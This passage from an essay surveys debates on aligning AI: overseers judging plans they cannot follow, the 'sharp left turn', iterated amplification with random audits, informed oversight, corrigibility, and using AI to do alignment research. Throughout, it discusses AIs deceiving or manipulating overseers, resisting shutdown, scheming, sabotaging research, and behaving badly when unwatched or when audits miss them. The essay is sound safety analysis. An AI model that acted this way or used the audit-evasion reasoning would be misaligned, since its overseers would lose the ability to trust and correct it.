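Soares developed this point in notes he wrote after the second session. He imagines a plan for a Silicon Valley startup that makes its owner rich virtually every time someone follows it. Such a plan must say what to do when competitors appear, perhaps by finding and exploiting their psychological weak points. A plan this reliable contains ways of getting back on course after each obstacle, and Soares thinks that makes it frightening no matter who or what wrote it. He compares it to a laser that refocuses in fog and finds its way around mirrors. In this comparison, shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and correcting its aim is like putting up mirrors. People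 who want to be able to do these things are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference, which he calls a very unnatural thing to ask for.

This raises the stakes of the overseer's choice, which Christiano illustrated with his particle accelerator. If she refuses every plan she can't follow, she loses the ones that were her reason for using the AI. If she approves them, their ability to stay on course becomes dangerous whenever the course is wrong. Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in the list of lethal problems he published in June 2022. He argued that an AI whose plans people could fully check would have to be much weaker than they are in that field, because people can't even vouch for the plans of an unaligned human who is as smart as they are and trying to fool them. He compared the problem to a thirteenth-century engineer who studies the complete design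 of an air conditioner and still can't see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of nature he has never heard of.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one part of this, that a plan which works in a hostile and complicated world must be able to cope with surprises. This is plausible, and Ngo mostly granted it. Getting from there to the overseer's dilemma requires assuming that she can't check a plan unless she could more or less have thought of it. Sometimes she can, as with a mathematical proof, which is Yudkowsky's own example. If aliens promised humanity an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, he thought an AI might find the proof by recombining a vast store of shallow patterns, without coming to understand mathematics deeply. A computer could then check it line by line. He told Ngo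 that if any pivotal act consisted only of proving theorems, he would drop everything else and work on that, but he denies that any such act exists. So this step depends on which tasks humanity needs done, which we can't learn from the theory of search.

Requiring an overseer to foresee every effect is also very strict. Nobody foresees every effect of a new drug or a trade treaty. An overseer with an honest AI might reasonably approve a plan she only partly understands. The standard makes sense only if she must assume the AI may be working against her, which brings back the assumption about hostile errors from the imitation dilemma.

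### What Ngo disputed, and what Yudkowsky conceded

Ngo's main objection concerned AIs only slightly more capable than people. He accepted that in the limit of very advanced capabilities, one can reason only from the work to be done. But he thought early systems could spend 99% of their effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people, and that training could reduce the 1%. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing nanotechnology spent 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, it would kill them, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought.

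Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But he thought ordinary training might not produce a system that cared only about hypotheticals, and that anyone could undo the restriction by describing the real world to the planner as its next hypothetical. Ngo suggested limiting the planner to short, high-level descriptions. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line computer command that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. That plan is short and completely safe, but useless because producing it took no hard thinking.

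Ngo's evidence that understanding can exist without goal-seeking was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but couldn't stay coherent for long. He suggested that its training had never required it to persist. Developers have since trained models on long tasks with many steps, the kind of training Ngo proposed leaving out, so GPT-3's limits are weak evidence about current systems. Yudkowsky instead thought GPT-3 had memorised many shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers wouldn't turn it into a general intelligence.

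Yudkowsky conceded that his theory rules out very little, and said he was describing what developers will get by default in the short time they have. He thought one could in principle build an AI that drives red cars superbly and blue ones badly. But the first AI to come out of training that drives red cars well will also be able to drive blue ones. When Ngo asked about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky answered that if designing it were the same kind of problem as predicting how proteins fold, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program. He didn't expect this, but he ranked a narrow nanoengineer of that sort among the more plausible miracles.

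Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't fully explain how he knew. He compared his grasp of consequentialism to seeing that the order of addition doesn't matter, and said that people might need homework exercises he had not managed to write. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was trusting one big abstraction too much, as he had in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky had by then acknowledged that AI capabilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, which had surprised him. His intuition about consequentialism may still be right, but other people can't use it as evidence if he can't pass it on to them.

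### The sharp left turn

Even if approval can't filter dangerous plans, an agent might have learned to defer to people so thoroughly that it never wants to propose one. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that this habit will fail just when people come to depend on it. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will work far beyond the situations it trained in, well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the alignment it showed in training won't extend with them. He calls this moment the sharp left turn.

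Soares describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in plain English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI's skill at avoiding mistaken beliefs carries over to the real world, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

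Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training lead to good reasoning, because an AI that reasons badly makes predictions that fail, and training corrects it in much the same way whatever the subject. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what people want, because a mind can pursue almost any goal competently. Soares calls the goal a free parameter. Whatever its goal, the AI will usually do better at reaching it if nobody switches it off, so growing competence works against the habits of deference that OpenMind trained.

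Soares's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, and gave them a taste for food and sex that served this purpose. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. This is one striking example, and Soares writes that he is "flatly summarizing" his point "instead of arguing for it". So in this essay he assumes that the jump is large and sudden, though he gives reasons for expecting abilities to spread further than goals.

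Readers questioned the analogy. A commenter on the 2018 exchange points out that evolution did nothing to keep its creatures on target, whereas developers can test an AI in situations where the intended goal and its imitations diverge, and can use an overseer almost as smart as the AI. The commenter adds that making an AI correctable is more like breeding an animal for docility, which breeders do manage, than breeding it to care about some precise goal. A commenter on Soares's essay accepts that doing science and pursuing goals may have the same underlying structure, but asks why they should arrive together. Matter and energy are equivalent, this commenter notes, but nobody could have inferred from this that the industrial revolution would let people manufacture matter, because even a little matter takes far too much energy to make.

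If Soares is right, the turn marks the guarantee threshold for any agent whose safety depends on trained deference. Before the turn, the agent still defers, but it hasn't yet mastered the fields he has in mind. He concedes that his view is awkward to test. He might change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if an AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he can only say that he hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. He said in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions would not count as evidence against him. Good behaviour from approval-trained systems before the turn therefore fits his prediction as well as it fits Christiano's.

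## Christiano's case that approval can be extended step by step

Yudkowsky's dilemma depends on the overseer staying the same while the agent improves. Christiano accepts that Hugh, working alone, cannot judge an agent far more capable than he is. He proposes to increase Hugh's abilities at the same rate as the agent's, so that no agent ever surpasses its overseer. Each new agent is only somewhat more capable than the previous one, which helps Hugh judge it.

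### How an agent can help to judge its successor

Christiano argues that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for much longer, just as a mediocre chess player with a whole day can find the fault in a move that a strong player made in a second. The smarter agent, he argues, can then oversee one that is smarter still. He expects this process to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits how intelligent the agent can be.

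The original approval-directed design needs only a small change to allow this. Arthur still acts on its prediction of how Hugh would rate each action, but Hugh may now consult another copy of Arthur before he gives a rating. That copy also acts on Hugh's predicted ratings, and Hugh may consult a further copy before giving those. This rule defines the endless chain before Arthur takes its first action. In practice, developers would ask the real Hugh to rate a random sample of Arthur's actions and train a model on his answers. At first Arthur is little help, so Hugh rates more or less alone. As ratings accumulate, Arthur becomes a better assistant, which helps Hugh give better ratings for Arthur to learn from.

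### The IDA loop

IDA turns this idea into a training procedure. Ajeya Cotra's guest post for Christiano, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, presents it as a way around the tradeoff between outcome-based training, which can discover new methods, and safer training, which keeps an agent close to what people can already do. IDA uses the safer training in every round and gets its extra ability from teamwork between rounds.

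With the details that Zhu adds in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with a weak agent, A₀.
2. Amplify: give Hugh many copies of the current agent, Aₙ. He splits a question into parts, the copies answer the parts, and he combines their answers. Call this team Tₙ.
3. Distil: train one fast agent, Aₙ₊₁, on the team's judgement. Aₙ₊₁ learns to imitate the team's answers and earns a reward when the team approves of its own. The team also questions it about its reasoning, and now and then picks an answer at random for a thorough audit, with a severe penalty for any sign of subversion.
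4. Return to step 2 with Aₙ₊₁ in place of Aₙ.

Yudkowsky had complained that the scheme needs a dangerously powerful AI to get started. Cotra assumes that A₀ already has nearly human abilities, but a reader commented that this is misleading and that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. Cotra's own pseudocode starts from a random model, which Hugh ignores in the first round, so A₁ learns from Hugh alone. This avoids Yudkowsky's complaint in the first round, though later rounds still need a model able to learn what a whole team does. Zhu imagines a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia, whose developers restrict how long it can reflect so that it is too limited to do anything dangerous without the overseer noticing.

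Another comment on Cotra's post shows how fast the scheme would grow if distillation were perfect. Let A₀ be a rock, and let each team consist of Hugh and two copies of the current agent. Then A₁ does the work of one person, A₂ of three, A₃ of seven, and Aₙ of 2ⁿ − 1. Ten rounds produce the equivalent of 1,023 people, and twenty produce more than a million. Each is a copy of Hugh thinking for a short time, and MIRI doubts that even a million such short contributions can be combined to produce a hard idea.

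### Two rounds on the plans for a bridge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Suppose the document contains the plans for a bridge, and A₀ can answer only simple questions about a single paragraph.

Hugh can't hold a hundred pages in his head, so in the first round he works on one chapter at a time. For the chapter on foundations, he asks one copy of A₀ what the soil survey found at the north pier and another what the chapter assumes about the soil. The survey found groundwater two metres down, but the chapter assumes dry clay, so Hugh writes down that the north pier may sink. The chapter takes him an afternoon. Developers repeat this with many chapters from many documents and train A₁ on the results. A₁ can then list the risks in a chapter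 within seconds.

In the second round, Hugh gives each copy of A₁ a whole chapter. When one reports the problem with the pier, he asks another how the deck would behave if the pier sank by five centimetres, and a third whether the schedule leaves time to drain the ground. Their answers show that the bridge would probably have to close in its first winter, a risk that appears in no single chapter. Developers train A₂ on the team's work, and it learns to answer the question about the entire plan.

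The team marks A₂'s answers according to how much it approves of them. Suppose A₂ ranks the pier only fourth among the risks and explains that drainage will deal with it. A copy of A₁ looks up the drainage plan and finds that it stops short of the north pier, so the team gives the answer a low mark. In an audit, the team would check every claim in the explanation this way and look for signs that A₂ had played down the risk because cheerful reports tend to get better marks.

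### Two steps forward, one step back

A₂ will be worse than the team it learned from, because it has to do alone and in seconds what took Hugh and his assistants far longer. Zhu describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. This loss helps with safety because it leaves A₂ stronger than A₁ but much weaker than Hugh with many copies of A₁. The team should therefore be able to evaluate every part of the reasoning behind a plan that A₂ proposes. If this holds in every round, the guarantee threshold rises along with the agent.

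Thorough checks cost too much to run on every answer, and this is why the team audits at random. The penalty has to make up for the answers it doesn't audit. Let g be the extra reward for getting away with a deceptive answer, P the penalty, and q the chance that an audit both happens and catches the deception. Deception earns less than honesty on average when

q·P > (1 − q)·g.

If the team audits one answer in a hundred and catches every deception it audits, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If it catches only half, the penalty must be more than 199 times the gain. If the team can't recognise deception at all, q is zero and no penalty is large enough. If the team sometimes mistakes honest answers for deceptive ones, a very large penalty would also teach the agent to say as little as possible.

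The case therefore depends on the quality of the audit, as Zhu acknowledges. He compares the agent to a company that could falsify its accounts, and says the extent to which companies do this depends on how thorough, frequent and painful their audits are. He admits that nothing guarantees that an agent's explanation matches its actual reasoning, but he thinks honesty is probably the easiest way for the agent to earn its reward, since a false explanation has to agree with everything else the team can check.

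Hugh's role shrinks as the rounds go on. Christiano expects that by the time developers are training a superintelligence, the human will contribute very little, and several copies of the current agent will act as the overseer. At that point, "Hugh approves" means that the approving system was itself approved by an earlier one, in a chain that leads back to Hugh. Christiano has to show that Hugh's judgement is preserved through the whole chain.

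### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, then all connected with OpenAI, tried the loop on five small computing puzzles. In one, the model sees a list of where each of 64 numbers leads and must work out where, say, 16 jumps from a given number end up. This question can be split by asking where eight jumps lead, and then where eight more lead from there.

The model's answers are random at first, but it soon learns to answer questions that need no help, such as where a single jump leads. Two one-jump answers then combine into a two-jump answer, which the model learns in turn, and six doublings take it from one jump to 64. It is trained only on the combined answers of a slightly better team that contains copies of itself, with no correct answers supplied from outside.

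On all five puzzles, Christiano and colleagues found that the loop worked almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Errors did not compound on these puzzles, even though nothing outside the loop corrects them.

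The results are weak evidence for the wider scheme. A hand-written program did Hugh's job of splitting the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split real tasks. The training also used only imitation, without the approval rewards, questions about reasoning or audits that are supposed to provide most of the safety. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI said it was publishing the idea at a very early stage because it might prove a scalable approach to safety.

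Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the team, perhaps by treating it as a whole. They see this as an advantage, because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be very inefficient. But it also means that the agent may not follow the team's steps, which are what Hugh approved.

The puzzles also don't settle a question that Yudkowsky raised about the model for IDA. Cotra compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, a search uses those suggestions to look further ahead, and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects that this program can use the rules of Go to determine whether it has won. Without such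 a score, he argues, a system that consults itself for longer can only settle on the opinion it was going to reach anyway. Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believes that people who think for long enough arrive at good enough answers to the questions we face.

### Misalignment as a product of optimisation pressure

Christiano argues that a team of trustworthy agents can be trustworthy because misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system", which developers can try to leave out. He does not argue that the team is trustworthy simply because its members are.

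The bridge example shows what such a pressure might be. Suppose the team writes ten thousand versions of its report, and Hugh keeps the one he likes best. Some versions will happen to be misleading in a way that pleases him, even though no writer intends this, and picking his favorite will tend to select one of them. If Hugh instead asks his assistants to check each risk and writes the report from their findings, no part of the process searches for text that pleases him.

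In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano describes his plan as an induction. The plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them into more capable agents without introducing any, and repeat. If the first agents do no harmful optimisation and no round introduces any, then no later agent will do any either, however capable it becomes. The argument does not require any agent to have perfect values or judgement.

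Christiano concedes that aligned agents can together carry out misaligned optimisation, and that "then we're back to square one". Yudkowsky expects this to happen. If a system much smarter than the individual workers learns to make them report high approval, he thinks it will by default find ways to manipulate them, because people are not secure systems. Christiano thinks they disagree about whether teams can become more capable without such optimisation, which is a question about how far hard thinking can be divided up.

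The distillation step raises a further difficulty because it rewards Aₙ₊₁ for answers that the team approves of, which creates optimisation pressure to please the team, even by deception. Christiano again relies on informed oversight. He expects the smarter overseer, who can inspect the agent's reasoning, to keep deception from being rewarded.

### Corrigibility as a broad basin

Small errors could still add up over many rounds, even if no round adds a harmful pressure. Christiano expects otherwise because he thinks corrigibility can repair itself. *Corrigibility* starts from the usual expectation that an agent will build successors that share its preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of Hugh's, the successors inherit the distortion and perhaps add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants successors whose preferences are closer to Hugh's than its own are.

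He therefore describes a broad basin of attraction, meaning a set of starting points from which an agent moves towards acceptable behaviour. Agents are usually pictured as walking on a balance beam, where any stray step is a fall, but he pictures them as walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stray step leads back towards the path.

The claim applies to a particular kind of corrigibility, in which the agent turns off when Hugh presses the button because Hugh wants it to turn off. Other designs would make an agent accept correction because it shares Hugh's long-term values and sees correction as a way to achieve them. Christiano thinks this is fragile, since a slight difference in values would make the agent and overseer adversaries.

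He also admits that the ravine is a simplification, because some small changes to a mind would send it over an edge. Developers therefore have to choose a design that makes such changes unlikely, and he argues that act-based agents meet this condition. The crater described earlier concerned how precisely one agent must understand Hugh. He uses the ravine to make a stronger claim about what happens when agents train or design other agents.

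Zhu objects that if Hugh asks a well-meaning assistant to check that things are going as planned, and the assistant delegates the job to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the last assistant will have a badly distorted idea of what Hugh cares about. Christiano's scheme is meant to avoid this by passing on corrigibility instead of values. But corrigibility could become distorted in the same way, which would leave the problem unsolved.

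Christiano replies that errors affect the two differently. Zhu says the property that must survive is something like alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A cautious agent wants to learn more ways things can go wrong, and learning them makes it more cautious. When it isn't sure what Hugh would approve of, it asks, and the assistants above it either answer confidently or pass the question on. Zhu compares such an agent to someone who cares about the truth and knows they reason badly in places. Such people tend to hold truer beliefs over time, whatever they believed at the start. Christiano also thinks it helps that corrigibility is simpler than human values.

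The reply gives a good reason to expect an agent to correct errors it can recognise, but less reason when the error is in its idea of helpfulness. Suppose an assistant has learned that being helpful means keeping Hugh free from worry. More caution will make it better at hiding alarming news, and it will see this as an improvement. Christiano would say that such an agent is outside the basin, and that Hugh's objection is easy to predict. The disagreement is then about how wide the basin is, which no one has measured.

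According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks people should rely on corrigibility only if they can write it down in a form simple enough to check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while less able than humans might behave in extreme ways when it became much more intelligent and reconsidered the principle. Christiano replies that supervising the agent's individual reasoning steps would build corrigibility into the way it reasons, so the agent would not hold it as a principle to look up and reinterpret. He gave roughly even odds that people can state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and that it would play an important role in analysing AI systems.

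He also expected to see evidence early. An agent gets better at predicting its overseer as it becomes smarter, so if modest systems can predict that people dislike being misled, superintelligent ones will be able to as well. This is surely right about the ability to predict, but it does not show that the agent will act on the prediction, and Soares expects that step to fail at the sharp left turn. Christiano also says that learned corrigibility is not enough protection against failures of reliability, in which an agent behaves well in training and badly in some new situation.

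There is little direct evidence for Christiano's claim. Max Harms proposes training an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, because an agent with any other main goal has reasons to resist correction. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. Christiano instead expects corrigibility to result from training an AI to satisfy Hugh's short-term preferences, so even a successful test of Harms's design would support only part of Christiano's claim.

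### Keeping up with unsafe designs

Christiano wants a safe agent that people will use, so he is looking for a safe version of whatever technique the unsafe projects are using. He thinks competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were completely secure, careful people could use their own land and resources to develop AI as slowly as they liked. As things are, whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with more of the world, and most people also want nicer things next year. He therefore considers even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless.

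Distillation makes this conceivable. A team of Hugh and a thousand copies would be slower than almost any rival, but developers would deploy only Aₙ₊₁, a single model distilled from the team, which should cost about as much to run as an unsafe model of the same size. The cost of training is less certain, and Cotra leaves it as an open question. Twice the computation per question, as in the 2018 puzzles, would be well within Christiano's limit, but that figure excludes audits and treats Hugh, a hand-written program in those experiments, as free. Distillation also has to preserve enough of the team's ability. If each round lost nearly all the ability the team had gained, the agents would be safe but would improve too slowly to be useful.

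Christiano asks less of the finished agent than Yudkowsky's talk of pivotal acts might suggest. According to Zhu's FAQ, the agenda does not try to produce such things as an AI that can prevent nuclear war by itself or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. The FAQ compares the AI assistant to a team of 1,000 competent people, who could make substantial progress on such problems in ten years. The assistant would offer similar help faster and at much lower cost. In the ideal doubling scheme, where each copy of Hugh works for one day, 22 rounds would supply more than the team's 3.65 million days of work, though days of work are a crude measure of what a team can achieve.

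Zhu imagines two countries racing to build powerful AI, both aware of the danger but unwilling to limit their own systems. Because each side's AI stays under its operators' control, the AIs help them negotiate a treaty, and researchers then use the peace to solve the deeper problems of AI safety. In a worse version, the countries fight, and the side with the stronger AI sets up a world government. Zhu considers this better than extinction because humans remain in control.

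Christiano's goal is similarly modest when it comes to mistakes. Zhu sees a potentially severe problem in an assistant that leads its user to a drastic, false conclusion while thinking only in ways the user approves of. But a brilliant human assistant could do the same by accident. Christiano wants an agent that never tries to harm or manipulate its operators, and he isn't trying to prevent accidents of this kind.

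This lowers the usefulness threshold less than it may seem, because Zhu also states the aim as building "arbitrarily powerful" assistants that can compete with unaligned ones. An assistant that has to match the strongest unsafe AI at every stage must exceed the level of 1,000 competent people if its rivals do.

### The parts Christiano calls unsolved

Christiano regards informed oversight as a hard problem even though the overseer in his scheme is always smarter than the agent. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. A strong agent B, which cares about some quantity U, oversees a weak agent A and gives each action y that A produces a reward B(y). Training works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict any errors in B's rewards. A then does best by trying to produce what B wants. But if A knows of even one kind of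 action that B overrates, it gets more reward by choosing that.

This can happen even though B is more intelligent, because A may know facts that B does not. Plagiarism is the standard example. An overseer that rewards an agent for original art may judge art far better than the agent does, yet not notice when the agent knowingly copies a painting the overseer has never seen. The same could happen with the bridge, if A₂ took its foundation calculation from a report on a different site and the numbers looked reasonable to the team. Letting the overseer see everything the agent sees doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent that guards a computer network might recognise an intrusion in traffic that its overseer doesn't understand.

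The overseer therefore has to know everything the agent knows that is relevant to the action. In December 2022 Christiano described one way to arrange this, in which the agent that makes plans and the agent that judges them are parts of one network and receive the same data. People assisted by AI rate the consequences of plans to train one part, and rate the accuracy of answers to train the other. He said his own work focused on the case where the planning part has some implicit understanding of the world that the judging part doesn't use. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC's 2021 report had left unsolved in the worst case.

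Auditing also can't guarantee good behavior in the worst case, because even a perfect audit covers only the situations that come up in training. An agent might pass every audit and still behave disastrously on some rare input, or when it can tell that nobody is checking. Christiano hoped that red teams could find many of these failures in advance, by inventing situations that would tempt an agent into subversion, and that proofs could rule out others. When Zhu wrote his FAQ, neither method came close to providing a guarantee, and Zhu thought that one might require substantial progress on research like MIRI's.

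Both require transparent reasoning. The questions in step 3 are useful only if the agent describes its own reasoning truthfully and in terms the team understands. According to Zhu, Christiano was concentrating most on this part of the agenda in 2018. It includes the general question of how people can understand what happens inside a neural network.

Christiano has said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible, so he does not treat them as refinements to a scheme that already works. He has also said he expects either amplification or distillation to contain almost all the difficulty of the original problem. He still thinks dividing the problem helps, because each half looks easier than the whole and researchers can work on them separately.

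Eight years later, researchers still describe the general problem as open. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the question of how to supervise models that may surpass humans, and lists alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy among the fields where supervision is hardest. Its method resembles part of Christiano's loop. Developers pause training at intervals, collect new written feedback from an expert, and use it to update the model that assigns rewards. Reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much less robust than those trained on the full written feedback. This is a reason for caution about the simplest version of approval, in which Hugh rates each action from 0 to 1, and it gives some support to Christiano's later view that the overseer has to ask questions as well as give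 marks.

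## The case that AI need only speed up alignment research

Christiano wants to make overseers good enough to judge very capable agents. Other researchers accept that people may be able to supervise only systems of about human ability, and propose using those systems for alignment research. A supervised system that works as well as a good human researcher, but faster and in many copies, could help people align its successor, which could then help with the one after that. The usefulness threshold would fall to roughly the level of a human expert, which may be low enough for human approval to still be meaningful.

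### Leike's minimal viable product

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed this in March 2022 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" from software startups, where it means the simplest version of a product that customers will find useful. The product he proposed is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

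Leike reasons that people can solve only a small fraction of all problems, and that they may be able to build an alignment research assistant even if they can't fully solve alignment themselves. The assistant doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try more things in parallel. It doesn't need access to the internet or any other contact with the outside world. It also doesn't have to reveal everything it knows, as long as it sometimes provides something useful, so building it doesn't require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC had left unsolved in the worst case.

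The plan does require people to recognise good ideas. Leike told 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. He asks readers to imagine the best of 100, or even a million, alignment ideas from a future language model. He also argues that people who can't evaluate such proposals even with AI help will have the same trouble with proposals from other people.

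Evaluating proposals can be easier than generating them and still be too unreliable. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is sound, and reviewers accept every sound proposal and one bad proposal in 1,000. From a million proposals, they would accept the 100 sound ones and about 1,000 bad ones, so an accepted proposal would have only about a 9% chance of being sound. Experiments could then rule out most of the bad ones, if the flaws show up in testing.

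Leike also acknowledges a risk that his plan might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Researchers doing empirical alignment work spend most of their time on the same activities as ordinary machine learning researchers, so a system that helps with one kind of research will probably help with the other. He expects companies to automate machine learning research anyway, in which case his plan would have little effect on the overall pace of AI progress.

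OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discusses it in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team aimed to align superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

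The strategy continued after the team ended. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will hand safety work to AI once AI starts improving itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says the companies fear that humanity will otherwise be "left in the dust".

### Carlsmith's argument for the indirect route

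Carlsmith gave the plan its most careful defence in April 2025. *AI for AI safety*, the essay that set out his general proposal, describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up AI development and another in which it speeds up safety work. If the first loop takes off while safety still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, he thinks disaster is likely unless developers hold back a great deal.

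In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith adopts Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" and defines it as AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build one themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and then work with it. He argues that building the MVP is no harder than building the superintelligence, so anyone who could take the direct route could also take the indirect one. The indirect route may also work where the direct one doesn't.

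This is a good argument against researchers who think people should solve the whole problem unaided. It has less force against MIRI, which doubts that anyone can take either route in time. Carlsmith suggests that, if neither route works, people could refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. He thinks automated research would still be valuable in that case for producing evidence of how dangerous the situation was.

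Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, people might supervise an automated project more loosely than Hugh supervises Arthur, by letting it run, evaluating its work as it appears, and stepping in only when they find a problem.

Much of the essay concerns how people could tell whether the AI's research is any good. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, which includes a lot of research on AI capabilities, they check whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct, and humanity has a good record of doing this. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can often only think about the question, and the record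 is much weaker.

He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science and that developers should automate this part first. The automated researchers could then study how AIs generalise, how to detect deception and how to help people judge difficult work, and their findings would help automate the conceptual part. He doesn't claim this will be enough. For example, he finds it hard to see how AI assistance could enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

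The plan could also fail if the AI schemes, meaning that it seeks power while misleading the people who oversee it. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that scheming won't arise, or that developers will detect and prevent it. He finds trying to get good research out of an AI that is already scheming "quite scary". Even with an honest AI, the plan could fail if developers didn't give the research enough time, computing power or staff.

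Carlsmith also expects any AI that could take control from people to be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. So before anyone loses control, there will probably be a period when someone has an AI able to do the research. Such an AI would be useful enough for his argument, but it might already be too dangerous to trust, and Soares expects that it would be.

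### Soares's reply, by way of Alice

Soares told Karnofsky in late 2022 that Karnofsky's essays on AI risk had left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. They argued about it at length in an online chat, and Karnofsky (2023) published the result in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares reviewed the whole post and broadly endorsed its account of his views.

They agreed that an AI would be dangerous if it could disempower humanity, pursued convergent instrumental subgoals, and did not reliably avoid obviously terrible actions such as deploying a bioweapon. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They also agreed that outcome-based training on increasingly ambitious and creative work would push an AI towards these subgoals, while teaching it to avoid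 only the terrible actions that its overseers could catch.

Karnofsky therefore proposed a method that he considered much safer. Developers train a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text until it has the raw ability to do the work of today's best alignment researchers. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to teach it to act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. Both men accepted that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, so the question was whether a realistic one would be too.

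If the method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think developers might get lucky with the first powerful systems, since more realistic methods share some of its advantages. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think they needed a major advance, such as a much better way to understand what happens inside a model.

Soares holds that useful research requires the model to learn instrumental habits. At first the model predicts Alice from shallow patterns. She says her favourite colour is blue, and when she finishes studying one neuron in a network she starts on the next. These patterns no longer help once she has decoded every neuron and must decide what to do with the results. Nobody has been in that position before, so the model has no example to copy.

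According to Soares, the model can then pick up the general habits that Alice relies on, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, gathering knowledge that may be useful later, and finding ways around obstacles. It has then learned the instrumental subgoals that both men consider dangerous. Otherwise, he argues, it works aimlessly, perhaps by decoding the first neuron again, and is useless.

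The habit that most worries Soares is reflection. A researcher whose approach has failed has to ask why she wanted it to succeed and what else would serve the same purpose. Soares thinks this is hard to separate from asking what she wants in general, and people who think hard about that question sometimes change their goals. If an AI does the same, nobody has a specific reason to expect that it will settle on goals people like. Another researcher commented on the post that an AI trying to make itself corrigible might find the original definition impossible to satisfy, and that if it then asked what else would serve the purpose, it would tend to find loopholes. But he gave the argument much less weight than Soares does, because he considers stepping back to reconsider the purpose a less central part of research.

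Soares's other premise is that reliable restraint takes much longer to learn than instrumental habits. People pursue instrumental aims constantly, so the training data are full of examples. The data contain far less evidence about why Alice behaves decently. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but she also wouldn't if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, since murder would be a poor way to do it. The model can therefore predict her behavior correctly while misunderstanding her motives.

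Soares also applies his sharp left turn argument to an AI that only has to do research. He expects failure to correct the model's mistakes about how to gain knowledge or options, but not its mistakes about decency. If he is right, choosing alignment research as the task doesn't help, because the same ability makes the AI both useful for research and unsafe.

### Karnofsky's answer, and where they left it

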